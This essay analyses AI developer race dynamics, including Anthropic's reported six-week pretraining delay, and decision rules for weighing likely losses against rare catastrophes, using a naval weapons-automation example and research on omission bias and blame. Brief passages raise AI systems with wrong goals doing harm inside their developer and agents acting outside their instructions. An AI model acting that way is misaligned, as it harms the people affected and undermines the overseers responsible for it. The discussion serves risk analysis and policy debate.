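Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum ability is 2, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, and a win is worth about 1, so it gains about 0.005. The added risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the others do the same. As they cut, a win is worth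 less because the AI is more likely to fail. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of 0.4, where the chance of a disaster is 60 percent.

With two teams, each would win half the time, so the expected loss from the same cut in safety is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. That equals the gain, so neither team has a reason to cut. Extra rivals raise the risk because a team that is less likely to win expects to lose less by being careless.

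The formulas also give the chance of a disaster when teams know more about ability:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If every team knows the others' abilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team could abandon all precautions.

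More rivals and more knowledge don't always increase the risk. With a maximum ability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, if each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The risk falls because the careless teams are the weak ones, and they are less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model is more useful for its reasoning than for its percentages, because real developers don't know their own safety level, and they release many systems, so they can learn from early failures such as the Hugging Face attack. The model also assumes that any gain in safety slows development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real, but argues that safety can also help a company compete, because some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and competitors then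 copy those practices. If he is right about recruits, the model overstates the pressure to cut corners, though nobody has measured by how much.

### The decisions of November 2026

On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A system with the wrong goal can do harm from inside the company that built it.

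Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

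The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will postpone dangerous AI by much less than the delay's own length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay, and says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because only one training run starts late, while Anthropic's other research continues.

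The 2 to 3 days are only part of the delay's possible benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to correct a bad goal or prevent a theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But the estimate suggests that the delay gives everyone else, including governments, almost no extra time to prepare.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for one especially risky purpose, research on improving later models. Lifland expects that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

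Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks all this misses the point. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop and not just slow down a little.

### Whether a careful developer should stop

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason resembles the case for fast weapons, since it treats a rival's lead as a loss imposed by an adversary.

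A rival's system helps the rival only if it does what the rival wants. If it has the wrong goal, it may harm both countries. In the racing model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, whoever causes it. This weakens the argument that one must hurry because the other side is reckless. A reckless rival is a reason to worry about accidents, and hurrying may make both sides more likely to have one.

A supporter of staying in the race can answer that someone will build the system anyway, so it is better if a careful developer does. Suppose a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of building a safe system, a careless one has a 40 percent chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The chance of a disaster is then 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 60 = 35 percent. If the careful developer stops, the careless one wins and the chance rises to 60 percent. Stopping would reduce the risk only if the careless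 developer, with nobody to race against, had more than a 65 percent chance of building a safe system.

That assumes the race doesn't affect how careful either developer is. If the careful one has to drop to 50 percent safe to keep an even chance of winning, and its rival drops to 30 percent to keep up, the chance of a disaster is 1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × 70 = 60 percent, the same as if the careful developer had stopped. So competing does some good only if the careful developer stays much more careful than its rivals and doesn't push them into taking more risks.

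Agreements avoid much of this problem because nobody has to give up the lead. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and the United States to seek coordination with China. He has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that others can check its promises. In the racing model, knowledge of each team's capability raises the risk, but evaluators could report on a company's precautions without revealing how close it is to its next model.

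Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. If that fails, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

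Developers could provide some of the missing evidence by recording, for each new model, how often agents acted outside their instructions, how much harm they did and how long staff took to stop them. If incidents became rarer as models improved, there would be less reason to slow down. If they stayed as common but became more harmful or harder to stop, Amodei's warning would be right, and a company would have good reason to hold back its next model whatever its rivals did. Outside evaluators at several companies could also record whether the others did the same or sped up when one company slowed down. Anthropic's six weeks are a first chance to observe this, though probably too short to change what its rivals do.

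## Rules for choosing between a likely loss and a rare catastrophe

Developers would need years to collect good records of how often their models misbehave, but they have to decide about the next model before then. Armed forces and trading firms are usually in the same position. All of them need a rule for choosing when their estimates are poor, and two people who agree on every estimate can still choose differently if they follow different rules.

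Suppose a navy is deciding how its ships should defend themselves in a campaign. If crews approve each shot, the navy expects to lose 20 units to the enemy, where a unit might be a life or a million dollars. If the ships fire automatically, it expects to lose only 4. But all the ships run the same software, and there is a chance *q* that a common-mode failure costs the navy another 2,000 units. Treating the 20 and the 4 as fixed amounts keeps the sums simple:

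| Units lost | No common-mode failure | Common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crews approve each shot | 20 | 20 |
| Ships fire automatically | 4 | 2,004 |

### The break-even probability

The expected loss is 20 with approval and 4 + 2,000 × *q* with automation. The two are equal when:

break-even failure probability = (20 − 4) / 2,000 = 0.8%

So automation is better on average if *q* is below 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125. The navy only needs to know whether *q* is above or below that figure. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who know a range but not the probabilities within it. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. The method can't settle the choice when the range includes the break-even point, as it would if the navy's experts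 put *q* anywhere from 0.1 to 2 percent.

Testing could narrow the range, but the navy would need about 375 realistic campaigns without a failure to be 95 percent confident that *q* is below 0.8 percent, by the 3/n rule for tests with no failures. At four campaigns a year, that would take about 94 years. The test is also likely to reject a good system. If *q* were 0.4 percent, half the limit, there would be a 78 percent chance of at least one failure in 375 campaigns.

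### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

The navy will probably have to rely on its engineers' analysis instead. If they report that *q* is one in a million, automation seems an easy choice. But that figure holds only if their reasoning is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out about risk estimates in general. The chance of a catastrophe has two parts:

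chance of catastrophe = chance the argument is sound × chance of catastrophe if it is sound + chance the argument is flawed × chance of catastrophe if it is flawed

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader should then put the overall chance at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

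Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the navy's engineers have overlooked a serious shared fault, and that ships with such a fault would suffer a common-mode failure in 5 percent of campaigns. Then *q* is about 0.1 percent, whether the engineers' own figure is one in a million or one in a billion. That is still well below the break-even point, and automation remains the better choice as long as the chance of an oversight is below 16 percent. But if an overlooked fault would cause failures in half of campaigns, *q* rises to 1 percent and the navy should keep its crews in the loop.

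Mistakes in careful work are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates are a rough guide at best to errors in weapons engineering, and a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion. But NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

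The problem is worst for very small probabilities. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater. Odds that small mean a disaster is practically impossible if the physics is right, but they don't measure how likely the physics is to be wrong.

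Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate close to zero can't fall much. A second, independent argument is a better reason to lower the estimate. If two independent arguments each have a 2 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 2,500, and the navy's *q* falls to about 0.002 percent. But the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes, and two teams of engineers might too.

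### Rules that ignore the probabilities

Someone who thinks all such probability estimates are worthless can use a rule that doesn't need them. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 20 units with approval and 2,004 with automation, so maximin rejects automation.

Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Approval loses 16 units more than automation if no common-mode failure happens, while automation loses 1,984 units more than approval if one does, so this rule also rejects automation.

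The two rules don't always agree. If a common-mode failure cost only 30 units, automation could lose 34, and maximin would still reject it because approval would lose only 20. But the largest regret would be 14 for automation and 16 for approval, so minimax regret would favor automation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret for precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because, in his view, taking precautions means avoiding the worst.

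Both rules have the drawback of ignoring how likely the failure is. In the original example, they reject automation whether *q* is 0.7 percent or one in a trillion. A navy that followed them would lose 16 more units in every campaign to avoid a failure that might never happen.

### When slowness can also be catastrophic

So far the example has assumed that human approval leads to some losses but carries no risk of catastrophe. Now suppose that the delay from approval also creates a 2 percent chance of a defeat with a loss of 2,000 units, and that automation removes this chance. The expected loss with approval rises to 20 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 60, and the break-even value of *q* rises to 56/2,000, or 2.8 percent.

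The rules that ignore probabilities now give the opposite answer. The worst outcome is a loss of 2,020 units with approval and 2,004 with automation, and the largest regrets are 2,016 and 1,984. Both rules favor automation, by margins of 16 and 32 units, and would do so even if *q* were 50 percent and automation lost an average of 1,004 units per campaign. Both would favor approval again if a common-mode failure caused a loss of 2,050 units instead of 2,000. Nobody could estimate the loss from a disaster that precisely, so neither rule is useful here.

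Some rules fall between the extremes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of worst-case reasoning that give bad scenarios more weight but not all of it. The table includes a simple version that counts the chance of a catastrophe double:

| Rule | Approval is safe | Approval has a 2% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Automate if *q* is below 0.8% | Automate if *q* is below 2.8% |
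| Lowest expected loss, catastrophes counted double | Automate if *q* is below 0.4% | Automate if *q* is below 2.4% |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | Never automate | Automate if *q* is below 2% |
| Maximin | Never automate | Always automate |
| Minimax regret | Never automate | Always automate |

The first three rules give very different limits when approval is safe but fairly similar ones when it isn't. In the second case, giving catastrophes more weight lowers the limit from 2.8 percent towards 2 percent but never below it, because both options risk a catastrophe. If *q* is 1 percent, all five rules lead to automation.

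So the choice depends much more on the difference between two probabilities than on the rule. On average, automation is better if *q* is below the chance that slowness leads to a catastrophe plus 0.8 percentage points. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent, the limit on *q* could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.8 percent. Measuring a 2 percent chance to within 0.4 points would take about 4,700 campaigns. Hegseth and his memo's critics could both accept the formula, since they disagree about the two probabilities in it.

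### Repeated use and ruin

People usually defend expected loss by pointing to long-run results. In the version where approval is safe, if *q* is 0.5 percent, automation loses an average of 14 units per campaign, against 20 with approval. Over 100 campaigns, automation saves an average of 600 units, despite a 39 percent chance of at least one common-mode failure. Over 500 campaigns, the chance of at least one such failure rises to 92 percent, but automation still loses less on average.

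Long-run averages don't help if losing 2,000 units destroys the fleet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such an unrecoverable loss "ruin" in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, however reasonable each risk seemed. Taking a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of ruin. They conclude that a decision-maker should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

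They apply this only to irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis elsewhere. They treat such harm as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The loss of one navy would probably not qualify, but a nuclear war might.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes the rule useless when every option carries some risk of ruin, because a 2 percent chance and a one-in-a-million chance both give an infinite expected loss. Soviet leaders faced such a choice, since they could be destroyed with or without Perimeter. Repeating a risk makes eventual ruin certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If *q* starts at 0.5 percent and the navy finds and fixes faults quickly enough to halve it after each campaign, the total chance of a failure never exceeds about 1 percent, however many campaigns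 there are.

A more practical rule sets a limit on the chance of ruin and then picks the option with the best average outcome among those that meet it. If the navy expects to fight 50 campaigns and will accept a 5 percent chance of ruin over all of them, *q* must be below about 0.1 percent per campaign, an eighth of the break-even point. The 5 percent is arbitrary, and the rule would reject a system just over the limit no matter how many lives it saved. The rule may also forbid both options, because if approval has a 2 percent chance of ruin per campaign, it has a 64 percent chance over 50 campaigns. The navy would then have to choose whichever option is less likely to ruin it, or redesign the system to limit the damage, for instance with a cap.

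Repetition can favour caution even when no single loss is fatal. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which the average money across many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, while each gambler's own money almost certainly shrinks by about 5 percent a round in the long run. This happens with a coin toss that adds 50 percent to a gambler's money on heads and takes away 40 percent on tails. One head and one tail turn $100 into $90, but a few very lucky gamblers win enough to raise the average.

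This happens because the results multiply. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that ups and downs slow long-run growth when gains and losses compound, but not when they simply add up. A navy's losses add up if its government replaces whatever it loses. They compound if the navy can rebuild only in proportion to what it has left. For a navy that wants the fastest long-run growth, the break-even value of *q* then depends on how much it has to lose:

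| Value of the navy before the campaign | Break-even *q* if losses compound |
|---|---|
| 100,000 units | 0.79% |
| 10,000 units | 0.72% |
| 2,500 units | 0.40% |
| 2,005 units | 0.11% |

A large navy can choose the option with the lower average loss, but a navy that a single failure would nearly wipe out should require the chance of that failure to be about seven times lower than the average-loss rule would allow.

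Ole Peters, who developed this approach with colleagues, presents it as a replacement for much of standard economics. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reject that larger claim. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that economists already assume people value an extra dollar less as they grow richer. A person who values money by the usual formula, the logarithm of wealth, would turn down the gambles Peters describes. The same formula produces every figure in the table, so the navy gets the same answer from either side's advice.

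### Using a range of probabilities

The navy may know something about *q* but too little to settle on one value. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). They began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name.

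No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think that black has less than a 50 percent chance in the second. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on red, they must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to 100 percent. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of possible probabilities and value each bet by its average under the least favourable one. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is that a person who likes two bets equally must like a mixture of them at least as much, because a mixture is a hedge.

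Under this rule, the navy uses the top of its range for *q*. When approval is safe and *q* lies between 0.1 and 2 percent, automation has an expected loss of up to 44 units, so the navy keeps human approval. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the highest expected loss is 14 units and the navy automates. When slowness can also be catastrophic, the navy compares the highest expected loss of each option. If the chance of defeat through slowness could be as high as 3 percent and *q* as high as 4 percent, those losses are 80 units for approval and 84 for automation, so the navy keeps approval by a narrow margin.

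The answer therefore depends on who sets the range. With a single value, the least-favourable rule is the same as expected loss, and with a range from 0 to 100 percent it is the same as maximin. One pessimist on the navy's committee could decide the outcome by insisting on a higher top figure. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* suggests a way to show how much the range matters. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and the least-favourable rule covers the cases where different probabilities favour different choices. If *q* is between 0.1 and 0.7 percent and approval is safe, everyone on the committee should accept automation. If the top of the range is 2 percent, they can reasonably disagree.

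The rule also seems too pessimistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which lists several milder ones. One takes a weighted average of the results under the best estimate and the worst-case estimate, with a weight that reflects confidence in the best estimate. If the navy's best estimate of *q* is 0.4 percent and its worst-case estimate is 2 percent, automation's expected loss is 12 units under the first and 44 under the second. The weighted average is below 20 if the navy's confidence in its best estimate is above 75 percent.

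Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object to all such rules because people who follow them may refuse free information. For example, someone holds a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin landed heads, so the bet is worth $50. A friend who has seen both the coin and a ball drawn from Ellsberg's second urn offers to reveal whether the statements "the coin is heads" and "the ball is black" match, meaning both are true or both are false. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the unknown chance of black. If they don't, it becomes the unknown chance of red. Either chance could be as low as zero, so someone who judges bets by the least favourable chance would consider this one worthless and would pay the friend to keep quiet.

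It would be very strange for a navy to prefer not to see a test report. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such effects come from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. This explains the behaviour but doesn't make it attractive. The navy can largely avoid the problem by deciding before each test how each possible result would change its choice.

### Precaution against catastrophic harm

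Governments have often written such caution into law as a precautionary principle, which generally means guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. In its strongest form, the principle requires action against any possible risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls that form "literally paralyzing", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that he attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom evenly balanced. This reply is good when approval is safe, but if slowness can also lead to a catastrophe, the dangers are balanced and the principle would paralyse the navy.

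The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, which he bases on the political philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Gardiner asks readers to choose between an option that pays $100 or gets them shot, and one that pays $50 or gets them a slap on the wrist. If they know nothing about the chances, the second is clearly better. He would use maximin when four conditions hold:

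- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

When approval is safe, the navy plausibly meets the first, third and fourth conditions, since one faulty CrowdStrike file disabled millions of machines at once. The second condition is more doubtful. A rich navy may care little about saving $16 million if a unit is a million dollars, but if a unit is a life, human approval means losing 16 more lives in every campaign, which no commander should treat as a small loss. Sunstein (2024) makes a similar objection to Gardiner's rule. The rule is plainly right when precautions cost almost nothing, but real precautions are usually expensive.

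The fourth condition guards against the objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that a tiny chance of an enormous enough harm could forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI risk, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A navy with a *q* of about 1 percent could make the same argument. Others doubt that a single rule can settle such choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does.

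In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein supported precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people tend to undervalue catastrophic losses. In his 2024 article, he replaces the fixed rule with two questions: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and what would people give up to avoid it? He also warns that a society that spends heavily on every catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for hazards that are 90 percent likely. He notes that in experiments on sharing out goods, most people want the highest average, provided that nobody falls below a decent minimum. A navy with similar preferences would automate to reduce its average loss, but only if it was sure enough that the fleet would survive.

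When approval is safe, Sunstein's questions support keeping it if the navy can bear the extra 16 units, because the worst case with automation is about 100 times as bad. When both options can lead to a catastrophe of about the same size, the questions slightly support automation, because it does better if nothing goes wrong. But that holds only if the navy knows nothing about the chance of catastrophe under either option, which Sunstein thinks is rare. More often, people can say that a risk is, for example, between 1 and 5 percent.

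If both of the navy's risks are in that band, no rule settles the choice, and someone has to guess roughly how likely each one is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when doing nothing is just another option, contested expert estimates are all anyone has to work with. Suppose the navy's best guesses are a 2 percent chance of defeat through slowness and a 3 percent chance of a common-mode failure. Approval then has the lower expected loss, at 60 units against 64 for automation. If the guess for a common-mode failure falls to 2.7 percent, automation has the lower expected loss by 2 units.

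## How blame affects the choice to automate

A formula for comparing losses works only if the officer applying it cares about total losses. Officers also know that an inquiry may follow, and that it may treat a missile that got through very differently from an airliner that the ship's own gun shot down. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in everyday choices called omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

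### The vaccination experiments

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran the best-known experiments in 1990. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes one in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. The researchers asked each person for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate.

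Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should have accepted a vaccine that caused up to 9 deaths per 10,000. Most people set their limit well below that. The reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept none. If the parents of a million children refused a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, then 400 more children would die than if they had all accepted it.

The reluctance shrank sharply when the researchers said that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. This matters for weapons because automatic fire usually kills different people from those it saves. For example, a ship's automatic fire might protect its sailors but kill the passengers in an airliner overhead.

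According to the abstract of Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, people were also more reluctant to vaccinate when some unknown group of children was especially at risk from the vaccine, even though the overall chance of death stayed the same. A hidden software fault is a similar unknown. Either the whole fleet has it or none does, and nobody can find out beforehand.

Real parents show a similar pattern. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to WPSU (2015), a public radio station in Pennsylvania, parents who objected to that vaccine would tolerate 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from a flu vaccine if the flu killed 10 per 10,000, while parents who vaccinated would tolerate 5.4. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura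 and Chapman in which adults who showed omission bias in an invented case were less likely to take a free flu vaccination.

### How strong the bias is

Another experiment involves no arithmetic. John, a club tennis player, is about to have dinner with a much better opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends the salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent orders that dressing himself and John says nothing. When researchers first ran the experiment in 1991, 10 of 33 people thought John behaved worse if he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

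Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version of a story. People who read about a harmful act rated it 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than others rated the harmful omission, and assigned 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations more responsibility for it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 means that a random reader of the act version would judge the character more harshly than a random reader of the omission version about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the versions made no difference.

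*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Some evidence suggested that journals published positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

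Omission bias is real but moderate, and it has serious critics. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate when the vaccine was about as risky as the disease. A clear majority chose to vaccinate. They think that people mostly avoid whichever choice they expect to regret, which leads some towards the vaccine and others away from it. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) replies that the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it. It also concludes that people are bothered mostly by causing harm directly, and less by acting as such.

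Both sides' findings suggest that people will be reluctant to use automatic weapons. A gun that fires on an airliner causes the deaths about as directly as anything can, and a commander can easily imagine regretting having switched it on.

### Why losses to the enemy seem to be nobody's fault

If an automatic gun kills a friendly pilot, investigators can trace the death to whoever bought the gun, approved its software or switched it on. But if a missile kills sailors because the gun was off, most people will blame whoever fired the missile. Baron and Ritov mention a similar asymmetry in American law, under which drug companies were liable for harm from well-made vaccines but not for harm from failing to make any.

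The vaccine answers give a rough idea of how much this could distort a decision. Someone who accepts 5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths counts a death from the vaccine as twice as bad. In the navy's choice between human approval and automatic fire, automation was better on average if the chance of a common-mode failure was below 0.8 percent. An officer who counts self-inflicted losses double will choose automation only if that chance is below 0.4 percent, and one who weighs them as the objecting parents did will choose it only if the chance is below about 0.2 percent.

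If the true chance is 0.6 percent, both officers reject a system that would have saved the navy an average of 4 units per campaign. The bias matters much less when one option is far better than the other. In the example of the ship in open sea, where automatic fire saved 12 lives and caused 0.2 deaths, even an officer who counted each self-inflicted death as ten would switch the gun on.

Counting a catastrophe double is sometimes reasonable, for instance if the fleet could not recover from it. That reasoning depends on the size of the loss, so it applies equally to a catastrophic defeat. Counting a loss double because one's own side caused it is a different choice, but an officer could easily present it as a judgment about the size of the loss.

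Preferring harm by omission to harm by action isn't necessarily irrational. *Nudging Immunity* allows that this preference might survive careful thought. Airline passengers haven't agreed to bear any of a warship's risks, and many people think a navy owes them more than it owes its own sailors. An officer who believes this should say so and state how much more weight they give to passengers' lives, so that others can dispute it.

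What counts as acting also depends on the starting point. Baron and Ritov report that people preferred to let things change when keeping them the same required an action. An officer on a ship whose gun is normally on standby has to act to make it automatic. On a base whose guns are always automatic, the officer has to act to turn them off, so the same bias against acting would favour automation. Whoever chooses the normal setting may therefore influence the outcome more than the officer on duty.

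### Blame for doing nothing

Sunderrajan (2021) notes in *Are actions better than inactions* that people tend to choose inaction when acting has drawbacks or its outcome is uncertain. An attack changes this tendency because it also makes the harm from doing nothing visible. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues showed this in 2002 with stories about decisions that turned out badly. When nothing had gone wrong before, people expected more regret from someone who had made a change than from someone who had left things alone. After an earlier bad result, such as a lost match, they expected the opposite.

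Jamison and colleagues unintentionally found something similar. Their participants expected slightly more regret after a harmful omission than after a harmful act, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations, although they blamed the act more. Action also brings more credit. Baron and Ritov asked 62 people about two investors who ended up with the same money, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. More than half thought the one who switched would feel better if switching had been the right choice, but 31 percent or fewer thought so if it had been the wrong one.

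Goalkeepers provide the best-known evidence of a bias towards action. Ritov, Michael Bar-Eli and others examined 286 penalty kicks in a 2007 article. Keepers stayed in the centre of the goal for only about 6 percent of the kicks but saved a third of those, compared with about 13 percent when they dived. The researchers suggest that a keeper feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving. The evidence is limited, because keepers made only six saves from the centre, and kickers would aim for the corners more often if keepers stopped diving.

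People may also lean more towards action when they decide for others. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes a survey in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. Military leaders always decide for others, so studies of personal choices may overstate how reluctant they are to act. But the survey's respondents did not face an inquiry if their choice went badly, as military leaders might.

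After the attack on the Stark in 1987, the US Navy relieved its captain of command and reprimanded him for failing to defend the ship. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the same waters, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy did not discipline its captain and later gave him a medal for his service in command. Two cases are weak evidence, and the nationality of the victims probably mattered too, but a captain who compared them could reasonably conclude that shooting was safer for his career than holding fire.

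The Pentagon built the same incentive into its procurement in 2026. In a January speech, Hegseth called testing barriers "operational risks" and promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress," according to Lopez. If an official delays a system for another month of testing, the delay will appear in the monthly figures on deployment speed, but a skipped test appears in no figures unless something goes wrong, possibly years later and in somebody else's unit.

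Such incentives can greatly shift the decision, as in the hypothetical case of an officer who cares only about avoiding dismissal. If the navy always dismisses officers for a common-mode failure and never for losses to the enemy, this officer will never automate. If it also dismisses officers for a slow defence in 3 percent of campaigns, the officer will automate whenever the chance of a common-mode failure is below 3 percent. At 2 percent, the officer will automate even though the navy's average loss per campaign is 44 units with automation and 20 with human approval.

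### The moral crumple zone

Leaders may also be able to pass the blame down. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person who receives it a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where the operators took much of the blame for mistakes they made in a confusing situation.

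In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving because false alarms made the car behave erratically. It relied on the operator to brake but had not designed the system to alert her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She was at fault, but the company had chosen a system that depended on her constant attention.

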